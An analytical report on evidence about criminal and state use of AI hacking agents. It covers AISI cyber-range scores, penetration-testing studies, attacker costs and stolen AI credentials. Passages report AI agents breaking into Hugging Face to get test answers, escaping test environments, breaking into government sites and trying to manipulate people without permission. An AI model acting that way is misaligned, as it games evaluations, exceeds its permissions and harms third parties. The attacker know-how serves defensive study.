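People who run fake AI servers can sometimes watch attackers use agents, which otherwise only AI developers can do. Attackers look for open servers on which to run models at someone else's expense, and a few have sent their own agents' work through a decoy. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that ran five agents this way after using up its paid credits. Many real servers are also open. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports more than 294,000 internet addresses with exposed AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Most presumably belong to ordinary users,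 so the count is a better measure of the opportunity for theft than of how many attackers exploit it.

### Criminal forums and surveys

Researchers also read the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), the security company Sophos found about 100 posts on AI across two forums, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the people posting were sceptical. These numbers are too old to describe criminals today, and they measured how much people discussed AI, not how much they used it. Sellers on these forums exaggerate what their products do, and someone with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it. Forum studies can pick up changes in interest, prices and complaints, but the share of posts about AI can't be used to work out the share of attacks that involve it.

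Surveys that ask companies whether AI-driven attacks have hit them rely on people who usually know less than an incident responder, and even incident responders have trouble telling whether an attack used AI. A manager who receives an unusually well-written phishing message may reasonably suspect AI, but good writing is weak evidence of an AI-driven attack.

### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

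In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security released a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that attributed roughly 80 percent of about 2,800 ransomware incidents to threat actors who used AI. The paper's subtitle made a stronger claim, that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven".

Unlike most of the other counts, the MIT paper measured AI use as a share of attacks. The problem was its count of the attacks that used AI. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the GTG-1002 report, objected that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. It also included Emotet, a malware operation that he said had been gone for years. MIT took the paper down in autumn 2025 after the criticism.

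Better evidence about the groups would have fixed only part of the problem. A gang that uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes is a threat actor that uses AI, but its attacks aren't AI-driven in any useful sense and may not involve an agent. John Hultquist of Google thinks it safe to assume that nearly every threat actor now uses AI for something. If he is right, anyone who takes the same shortcut today and counts every attack by a group that uses AI as AI-driven will get a figure close to 100 percent.

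### Who gains from a high number

Safe Security sells software for managing cyber risk, and most of the organisations that publish on this subject sell something similar. Check Point offers a service that shows customers what an "agentic attacker" would find on their systems. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026) argues that scanning the internet first-hand is essential for understanding such tools. It appears on the website of Censys, a company that scans the internet and advertises record growth from AI-driven demand. Anthropic and Google sell AI for defence as well as the models that attackers misuse.

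These interests matter more for some claims than for others. A count of exposed control panels is fairly hard to inflate, because a competitor can run the same scan and publish a lower number. It is much easier to exaggerate what the count means. In early 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) described only "early signs" of AI being used live in attacks. By July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) said that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator". Several of the cases from those months support a change in that direction, but the phrase doesn't indicate how many intrusions involved AI in that role.

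Some incentives lead to undercounting. An AI developer may prefer not to publicize how many criminals use its product, and a company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to say nothing, so we can't assume that every published figure is too high. The company may instead blame an advanced AI attack, because that makes it look less negligent than admitting it had left a default password in place.

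The larger distortion probably comes from findings that are never published. A security company that finds an agent in a client's network has a report that journalists will cover. If it looks properly for agents in another two hundred break-ins and finds none, it has little commercial reason to say so, even though those cases are needed to work out how common agent use is.

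## How reliable are agents in controlled hacking tests?

Reports of real intrusions rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they are a poor guide to how reliable agents are. In a controlled test, researchers choose the target and count every attempt. In the most striking result so far, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, an agent took over a well-secured practice network in all twelve of its attempts. Before April, no model had got through AISI's much easier network. But recent models still fail often on other tests, and none of these tests included a human security team trying to stop the agent.

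### AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is an isolated practice network for testing attackers or defenders. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network. It then has to explore, steal passwords and move between machines until it can copy data out of a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

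The early scores are out of date. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the best single run stopped at step 22. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before. The table uses tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, to measure how much work an agent could do.

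| Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (history) | The Last Ones | None | 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (history) | The Last Ones | None | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
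| Kimi K3, open-weight | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 steps on average with up to 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. A model that succeeds half the time will score six or more in about 38 percent of ten-attempt tests, and three or fewer in about 17 percent.

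Kimi K3's one success matters because anyone can now download the model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights after the test, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that Kimi K3 is still well behind the most capable American models, which reached step 28.5 on average. But an attacker running an open-weight model can discard nine failed runs and keep the tenth. These runs can also be cheap. AISI estimated in July that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither got as far as Kimi K3 did later.

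Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its makers tried to secure it properly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agents had a connection to the network but no login, and they had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

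AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the range contained no deliberately planted way in. The agents formed hypotheses about the secured systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* ("Twelve attempts, twelve successes", 2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI admitted it had not expected such fast progress.

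Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the agent is reliable, but an agent with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed all twelve times in about one in twenty such tests. The range was also easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's setup let the agent reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' main security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

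GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on The Last Ones, a network full of planted flaws, when The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported on it. But it never solved Zero Energy, a secured network, so doing well on the first kind of network evidently doesn't guarantee success on the second.

### Nineteen models and 300 servers

A test of 19 models in June 2026 covered many more targets but a much smaller part of an intrusion. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a server's address and told it to break in. They built 300 servers around 30 publicly known flaws. Each server ran one vulnerable program alongside one or three secure ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. The agent had about 40 steps and common hacking tools, including a toolkit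 of ready-made attacks.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the top score on the simpler servers, 69.3 percent, and did almost as well on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The lowest score was 10.7 percent, for Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are also out of date, even though the paper is only six months old.

Luo and colleagues attacked each server three times and counted a success if at least one attempt worked, so 69.3 percent isn't the success rate of a single attempt. If all the servers were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single attempt would have worked about a third of the time. Some servers were surely easier than others, so the single-attempt rate is probably higher than that, but it can't be above 69.3 percent. The test is also narrower than the number of servers suggests, because ten servers shared each flaw.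 A model that couldn't exploit one flaw could fail on all ten.

Models with greater general ability tended to score higher. On the simpler servers, the correlation between these scores and a general benchmark was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This suggests that developers can make a model better at breaking into servers without meaning to. The toolkit also helped. Gemini exploited one flaw that became public after its training data ended, because the toolkit included an attack for that flaw and Gemini chose it.

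### Beyond the first machine

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on breaking into web applications and spreading through company networks. GPT-5.5 did best, but on an average attempt it exploited 16.1 percent of the 110 flaws in the web applications and completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside networks. When success in any of three attempts counted, the scores rose to 28.2 and 43.9 percent.

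The agents' results varied a lot from run to run, so a single success can show that an agent is capable but not that it is reliable. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a server with a ready-made tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own attack on the same server and got in.

Most studies have too few runs to measure how dependably an agent succeeds. Luo and colleagues made three attempts on each server, and AISI usually makes about ten on each range. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, a paper from May 2026, ran each of four models 100 times against the same target with the same instructions, to separate capability (whether a model can succeed) from consistency (how dependably it does).

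The newest models are better, but their scores still depend heavily on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on a set of end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also asked the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

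### Agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, which Stanford researchers and their colleagues ran in 2025 on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws for up to ten hours, and gave several AI agents the same job. One agent used the researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directed other agents and a checking stage was meant to remove false findings.

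The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which 82 percent were valid. A cheaper version, running only on GPT-5, came seventh. It also submitted 11 findings, but only 55 percent were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. The agents' false findings had already passed the checking stage, which makes them more worrying than the percentages alone.

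In one false report, ARTEMIS treated the server's standard code for a successful request as proof that it had logged in with a default password. The server had actually rejected the password and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

ARTEMIS sometimes benefited from working without a graphical interface. The professionals gave up on one old server because their browsers could not load its page, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. It could also investigate several machines at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

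Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour for an agent, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so in 2025 its advantage was speed and breadth more than price. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well out of date, and costs and error rates may have changed a lot since. The comparison is still useful because it took place on a working network, where nobody had planted flaws for the agents to find.

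### Why long operations are hard

The newest models rarely fail at AISI's self-contained hacking tasks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more. But it failed in four out of ten attempts at The Last Ones, where it had to link many tasks together.

Part of the reason is that errors compound. In the earlier example, an agent with a 95 percent chance of success at each of twenty steps finishes about 36 percent of the time, while one with a 99 percent chance finishes about 82 percent of the time. A small improvement at each step can therefore greatly raise the final score. On a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, an agent needs about a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish 30 percent of the time, and about 98.4 percent to finish 60 percent of the time.

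A real agent can try again after a failure. If it gets one retry per step, with an independent 95 percent chance of success, each step fails once in 400 times, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 36 to about 95 percent. On this arithmetic, an agent that notices its failures and tries again hardly needs to be more accurate.

The assumption that attempts are independent is weak, because an agent that doesn't know how to do something probably won't know on the second attempt either. If half of the failures in the example are of this kind and retrying never fixes them, the chance of finishing drops from 95 percent to about 59 percent.

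In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7 percent of the network tasks on an average attempt. If its failures had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have completed about 68 percent of them at least once in three attempts. The actual figure was 43.9 percent, because the agent kept failing at many of the same tasks.

An early mistake can also ruin later steps. If ARTEMIS had made its false report about the login in the middle of an intrusion, it might have planned its next moves around an account it didn't have. Retrying those moves wouldn't help, because the error happened several steps earlier.

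In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent had to break into a company's internal wiki, find a password there for the code repository, and read the code to find a flaw in another system. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never learned that the other systems were within reach, and every later step failed as a result. An experienced human tester would have searched the wiki first, because companies often leave passwords there.

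The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of four weaker, open models on ten practice machines. Whenever a model failed a step, the evaluators gave it the correct result so it could continue. The models completed between 41 and 54 percent of the steps on average, but none fully broke into any of the machines. If an agent had a 50 percent chance at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

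Better memory may not solve the problem. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) gave agents an extra record of what they had covered, but neither of the two systems it tested improved. In the failures the researchers could inspect, the agent had usually found evidence of a way forward but hadn't committed to it. The more advanced system finished every attack in the study, including two that the older one never completed. The researchers expect progress to come from better planning, though they couldn't tell whether the more advanced system did better because of its model or its harness.

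A failed login stays in the log even if a retry succeeds, and too many failures may lock the account or crash the program under attack. In the twenty-step example, retrying raises the chance of finishing from 36 to 95 percent, but the chance of finishing without a failed attempt stays at 36 percent. The lower figure matters more to an attacker who has to stay unnoticed.

### What makes the scores too high

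These tests' most important omission is an active defender. AISI says its ranges up to July had no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to respond to its warnings. In the Stanford test, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a company with a night shift plenty of time to notice the attack and stop it. Liu and colleagues did put decoys and a simulated defender in some of their ranges, and their agents repeatedly set off the decoys.

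If a test does not penalise raising alarms, an agent that guesses a password on its hundredth attempt scores the same as one that guesses it on the first. This favours persistence, which works well against a practice network but is risky against a bank. Agents might behave more carefully if they were told that alarms mattered, but their scores would probably fall, because caution takes time and rules out some methods.

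Most tests also guarantee that there is a flaw to find. Each of Luo and colleagues' servers had a known one, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a server that has none. Zero Energy avoids this problem better than the other ranges, but it is a small network without cloud services, real employees or years of accumulated clutter. Unfamiliar live systems can confuse an agent, as the university's login page did. Live systems can also be easier to enter, because real organisations forget about old servers and reuse passwords. When AISI tested agents on a real system of its own, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150.

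Test designers also choose the target and the goal. Real attackers have to decide which organisations are worth attacking and, once inside, which machines matter. Liu and colleagues' agents were poor at choosing machines and wasted many steps on ones that had no weakness to exploit. Leaving these decisions out of tests matters less for an operation like GTG-20006, whose human operators chose each target, than for agents that have to choose for themselves.

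AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results overstate what a criminal could get from an ordinary OpenAI account. They are a better guide to what might happen if someone got past the safeguards or an open-weight model caught up. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its hacking tests, but warned that this estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big improvements of spring 2026.

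Agents can also score well without solving the task themselves. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to a security test. The break-in took hacking ability, but a score earned with stolen answers is weak evidence that an agent can do the intended task. A milder version of the problem arises when a model's training data already contains the solution to an old exercise.

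### What makes the scores too low

Tests often give agents a smaller token budget than a determined attacker would, and an attacker needs no special skill to buy more tokens. AISI normally limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. On its cyber ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

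Time limits have the same effect. Luo and colleagues stopped their agents after about 40 steps, and Liu and colleagues stopped theirs after two hours. Under a two-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed every attempt at Zero Energy, since its fastest run took more than five hours. Some of the lower scores from June may therefore reflect these limits as well as the models' ability.

Simple harnesses also hold agents back. AISI uses a basic one so that its results are comparable. Luo and colleagues concluded that the best models in their test failed mainly because of limited tools and poor use of them. In the Stanford study, GPT-5 did better than half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but better than only two of them in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. GTG-1002's operators put most of their own labour into a harness, which suggests that serious attackers know how much it matters.

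Finally, agents work without human help in these tests, but in most of the documented intrusions an operator could correct the agent. When Liu and colleagues told agents where the flaws were and what kind to expect, GPT-5.5's average score on web applications rose from 16.1 to 33.0 percent. An operator wouldn't know the answers in advance, but could tell an agent to move on from an empty machine or search the wiki for passwords. According to Zorz, AISI expects human guidance to improve results on Zero Energy too, but didn't measure by how much.

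## What goes wrong for attackers who use agents?

In real operations, agents report false results, write exploits that don't work and leave detailed records of their operators' instructions. Most of these failures matter much less to a criminal, who can try another victim for a few dollars, than to a spy who needs access to one particular target.

### Findings that attackers have to check

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's reports because some were false. Other groups have since built such checks into their systems. According to Anthropic, GTG-10007 told its agents to give evidence for each flaw they suspected, and GTG-50020 retested every finding before relying on it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen credentials before using or selling them, although people selling stolen credentials had good reason to do that before AI.

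These checks work well when a test has a clear result, as when someone tries a password. They catch an agent's false claims but not what it overlooked. If an agent wrongly decides that a website has no way in, it produces nothing to test. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, the agents failed at more than 1,000, and the operator could hardly have known which of those were secure and which the agents had misjudged.

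Checking is harder still when a program acts on a model's answer immediately. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which replies with where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the malware's instructions to the model included rules meant to stop it from making things up, so its author evidently expected false answers to be a problem. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist of Google described similar malware as "mostly experimental" and said he was watching for attackers to find something that worked at scale. Microsoft had said in March that reliability, operational risk and the delay in waiting for a model's reply were limiting such malware.

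Some inventions don't affect the work, such as the made-up severity score in the criminals' zero-day exploit.

### The PHP exploits that mostly didn't work

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably generated them.

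Spencer McIntyre, who directs exploit development at the security company VulnCheck, called many of the public exploits for the PHP bug "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Those that did run worked only in test environments or on applications with an unusual setup. Ordinary servers shuffle where a program keeps its data in memory, which makes it much harder for this kind of attack to hit the right place. VulnCheck had developed a way past that protection but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same.

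An attacker who lets an agent test its own exploits can easily be misled about whether they work. If the agent tests an exploit on a practice copy that lacks the real website's memory protection, it can truthfully report success even though the exploit would fail on the real site. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen threat actors use agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable. It also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Such testing may weed out a lot of broken code, but only if the practice system resembles the real one.

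Published exploits that don't work are weak evidence about serious attackers. Some people publish exploits for research or attention, and a criminal with a working exploit has good reason to keep it private. People also published broken exploits before language models existed, so telling whether the proportion of broken ones has changed would require a count from those years.

Working attacks on the PHP2Shell flaws did follow. The first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began soon after the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On 23 October dozens of experts told Greig that none of the attempts had succeeded, and the security company Sophos had just withdrawn a report of a successful one. But on 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers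 had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still described the situation late that month.

Attackers could also use the delay to prepare. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, told Greig that someone had built a scanner to identify vulnerable systems remotely, so several threat actors probably had lists of targets ready. On 22 October, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were running affected versions, and about one million were running a fixed version. An attacker with such a list can tolerate a hundred broken exploits if one works.

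### The attacker who moved on from better defences

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted attacker's failures comes from the attacker's own notes. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Their owners had left login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw.

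The number of organisations must be lower than 600, since AWS found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to the same owner or service provider. In several organisations the attacker also copied the complete database of account credentials and tried to get into the backup systems. AWS considers this possible preparation for ransomware, because a victim with no backups is under more pressure to pay.

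The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and draw up attack plans with expected success rates and time estimates. AWS rated the attacker's own skills as low to medium, but thought the collection of tools looked like the work of a well-resourced development team. The tools were less impressive in quality than in number; the one for exploring victims' networks, for example, was built with more attention to formatting its output than to working well, and it failed in unusual cases.

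The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, attempts repeatedly failed because victims had updated their software, closed the necessary connections or were running versions without the flaw. When a plan didn't fit what the attacker found, they couldn't work out why an exploit had failed or come up with another approach. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker generally left such networks alone and went after easier ones.

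AWS concludes that AI gave this attacker efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill. That fits the evidence, but it applies less to agents than it might seem to, because by AWS's description the models mostly wrote plans, commands and tools, and a human with limited skills had to make them work. An agent can revise the plan itself, which is what this attacker found hardest. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates didn't understand their victims' systems either, but they got further by letting agents explore them. They had different targets and began with stolen credentials, so the comparison is rough.

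However, an agent wouldn't have overcome every obstacle. If an organisation has patched a flaw, an exploit for it fails whether a person or an agent runs it. An agent can look for another way in, but that takes longer and there may not be one.

### What agents reveal about their operators

An attacker who uses a hosted model shows the model's developer the intrusion as it happens. The FortiGate attacker sent one AI service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. A hacker working alone would have had no reason to share that with anyone. Anthropic learned enough about GTG-10007 to identify two of its operators as students.

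Agents also need written records to work for long periods. GTG-10007's system saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions so that agents could resume a campaign where they had left off. Human intruders take notes too, but they can remember a good deal without them. An agent's records have to be stored on a computer, and anyone who gets into it can learn whom the group attacked and how.

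Attackers often protect these records badly. The FortiGate attacker left plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed several access tokens and the address of a server used in the operation. Attackers were this careless long before AI, but agents can make the exposed material more revealing, as with the exposed Cairn panels. Snorre Fagerland found that many apparently legitimate security testers had exposed their work in the same way, which could put their clients at risk. Many people, not only inexperienced criminals, seem to set up these tools before thinking about how to secure them.

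An AI developer that recognises an attack can ban the account, which stops every agent that depends on it. An intruder who loses access mid-attack may be left with tools on the victim's machines but no agent to direct them. PROMPTSPY's author seems to have planned for this, since the operator can remotely give the malware new access keys without reinstalling it. Google still disabled the assets behind the malware.

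Bans usually delay an attacker's use of AI rather than end it. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes threat actors who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and switch accounts as they use them up. A ban can still hurt an attacker if it comes at the wrong moment.

Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. The clearest examples come from AI companies' own agents. Claims Journal notes that these have escaped test environments, broken into government websites and tried to manipulate people without permission. A criminal's agent might delete data its operator hoped to sell, or attack an organisation the operator meant to leave alone. The risk is probably greatest for operators like the ShinyHunters affiliates, who might not notice a mistake in time. It is not known how often this happens to criminals, who have little reason to report it.

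### Stolen access and open-weight models

Attackers can reduce some of these risks by using someone else's account. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell stolen AI credentials, use them for computing at another customer's expense, and hide behind the owner's name, under which the activity appears. The French-speaking hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them.

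A stolen key hides an attacker's identity but not their requests, so Anthropic could still reconstruct the hacktivist's campaign. The key's owner may also notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key. In the two cases where Anthropic gives a duration, stolen keys supported attacks for a month or less. That is long enough to do serious damage, but stolen keys are not dependable enough for an operation meant to last years.

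Stealing access also takes work. The hacktivist built a program to search for exposed keys and test them, and other groups had to break into an organisation first. A stolen key gives an attacker only the access its owner had. GTG-50020's stolen keys, for example, didn't get it into the unreleased Claude model.

An attacker can buy access from a reseller instead, but the seller may be another criminal. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold what it described as cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. An attacker who bought this access would have run their agent on an unknown model and given a rival group a foothold on their own computer.

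If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer can read their requests, close their account or raise the price. They lose this protection if they pay a company to host the model, because that company then receives their requests. It may be less willing to help foreign investigators, but it still has the records.

Attackers who want this independence have to put in more effort and accept some loss of quality. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that open models could be harder to set up but were less expensive than closed ones. Large models need powerful hardware, and an attacker who rents it has to deal with a hosting company instead of an AI developer. The lag of a few months that the AI Security Institute estimated in July makes little difference to someone attacking websites with old flaws, but it matters more against a well-defended network, where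 an attacker may need abilities that only the newest models have.

Attackers can combine leading models with locally hosted ones. Otto reports that the system Google found turning software updates into attacks did this. If such a system lost access to one model, it could keep working with the others, though perhaps less well.

### What one break-in costs

The campaign against 1,200 websites is one of the few cases where the cost of failure can be estimated. Fagerland estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens, according to Claims Journal. That is about $4 per target. The agents got into roughly 100 of the sites, or about 8 percent, so each breach cost about $50, including the roughly eleven failed attempts for every success.

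Human labour would have cost far more. A professional tester paid $60 an hour, as in the Stanford study, would have cost $72,000 for just one hour on each of the 1,200 sites, or $720 per breach if the tester had broken into the same number. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents' low cost "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

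The $50 figure doesn't include the servers or the operator's time, though. The operator's instructions were very short, but somebody had to set up the panels and arrange the supply of targets. But if the operator had stolen access to the models, the true cost would be lower than the price of the tokens. More importantly, the figure covers only getting in, and a criminal still has to find something worth taking.

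The table shows how the cost changes under some less favourable assumptions. The changes are illustrations, not estimates of what happened.

| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| Model use only, with 100 breaches | $50 per breach |
| The operator also spends 100 hours, valued at $60 an hour | $110 per breach |
| The agents get into 1 percent of the sites instead of 8 percent | About $417 per breach |
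| Only one breach in ten leads to anything valuable | $500 per valuable breach |
| All three changes together | About $9,200 per valuable breach |

Any one of these changes leaves the campaign cheap, but together they raise its cost more than 180-fold. At $9,200, stealing a few card numbers from a small shop would probably lose money. Extortion could still pay very well, since GTG-50020 sought at least $1.5 million for the data from one intrusion. Whether the website campaign was profitable therefore depends mostly on what its operator could earn from the breaches, which nobody outside the operation knows.

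The FortiGate attacker's habit of giving up may have been sensible as well as a sign of limited skill. When trying another network takes so little effort, an attacker gains little by spending a week on one that is hard to break into.

### Why a spy can't afford the same failures

A spy who needs one particular ministry has to keep trying the same target, and any failure may give the campaign away. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of getting in, and each failed attempt has a probability *q* of alerting the target and ending the campaign. If the spy keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventually getting in is

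*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The website campaign's success rate gives a *p* of about 1 in 12. If half of failures end the campaign, the spy has about a 15 percent chance of ever getting in. If one in five does, the chance is about 31 percent.

Even if half of the roughly 1,100 failed attempts had alerted the website's owner, the criminal would still have had 100 breaches. An alert at one shop does little to protect another unless the owners quickly share what they learn.

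The formula also shows that a spy needs stealth as well as a reliable agent. When half of failures end the campaign, doubling the agent's success rate raises the spy's chance from 15 to about 29 percent, and halving the chance of being noticed raises it to about 27 percent. According to Otto, Google's researchers describe the automated tools in their November report as trading stealth for speed. That trade makes sense for someone attacking websites in bulk, but not for most spies.

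The spy's odds are probably worse than calculated here, because a ministry should be harder to enter than an online shop and an agent that has failed once often fails again for the same reason. An intelligence service can easily afford a hundred attempts at $4 each, but discovery may expose its other operations and make the target much more careful.

This helps to explain why GTG-1002's operators approved the important steps themselves. Spending a few minutes reviewing each of 1,200 websites adds up to a lot of work, but a few minutes is worth spending to prevent an embarrassing mistake in a government network. The same reasoning applies to a criminal who has spent weeks preparing to rob one bank. Some state-linked groups attack widely and can accept more failures. GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, and losing any one of them might not have mattered much. An attacker's tolerance for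 failure depends more on how many victims would be equally useful than on whether a government is involved.

### Which limits weakened during 2026

In March, Microsoft wrote that reliability and operational constraints were holding back large-scale use of agents. The FortiGate campaign was a good example, because its attacker had plans that were excellent on paper but couldn't adapt them. By the autumn, agents were navigating unfamiliar systems on their own for operators who knew little about those systems. Agents still failed at most of the websites in the largest documented campaign, but their operator could tolerate that. Unreliability had become much less limiting for criminals with many possible victims, partly because agents had improved and partly because each failure lost them so little.

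Losing access had also become less of a threat to attackers, who could steal another key, register another account or run an open-weight model. Each option took time, cost money or reduced quality, but a determined criminal could manage any of them. The most capable models were still harder to get, as GTG-50020 found.

It is less clear whether new exploits have become easier to write. The PHP flaws showed that people could produce hundreds of useless exploits with little effort. But Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may be one reason for the increase, but the count doesn't show how many of the exploits AI helped write, and one month may be unusual.

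Good basic security still stopped many attacks. In the FortiGate campaign, a second login step would have blocked much of the initial access, and installed updates stopped many of the later attempts. The PHP servers' memory protection blocked the public exploits for at least a few days, although McIntyre and others warned that it wouldn't do so permanently. Agents make it easier to search for whatever an organisation has forgotten to secure, so these measures protect best when they cover every system, including old ones that nobody uses.

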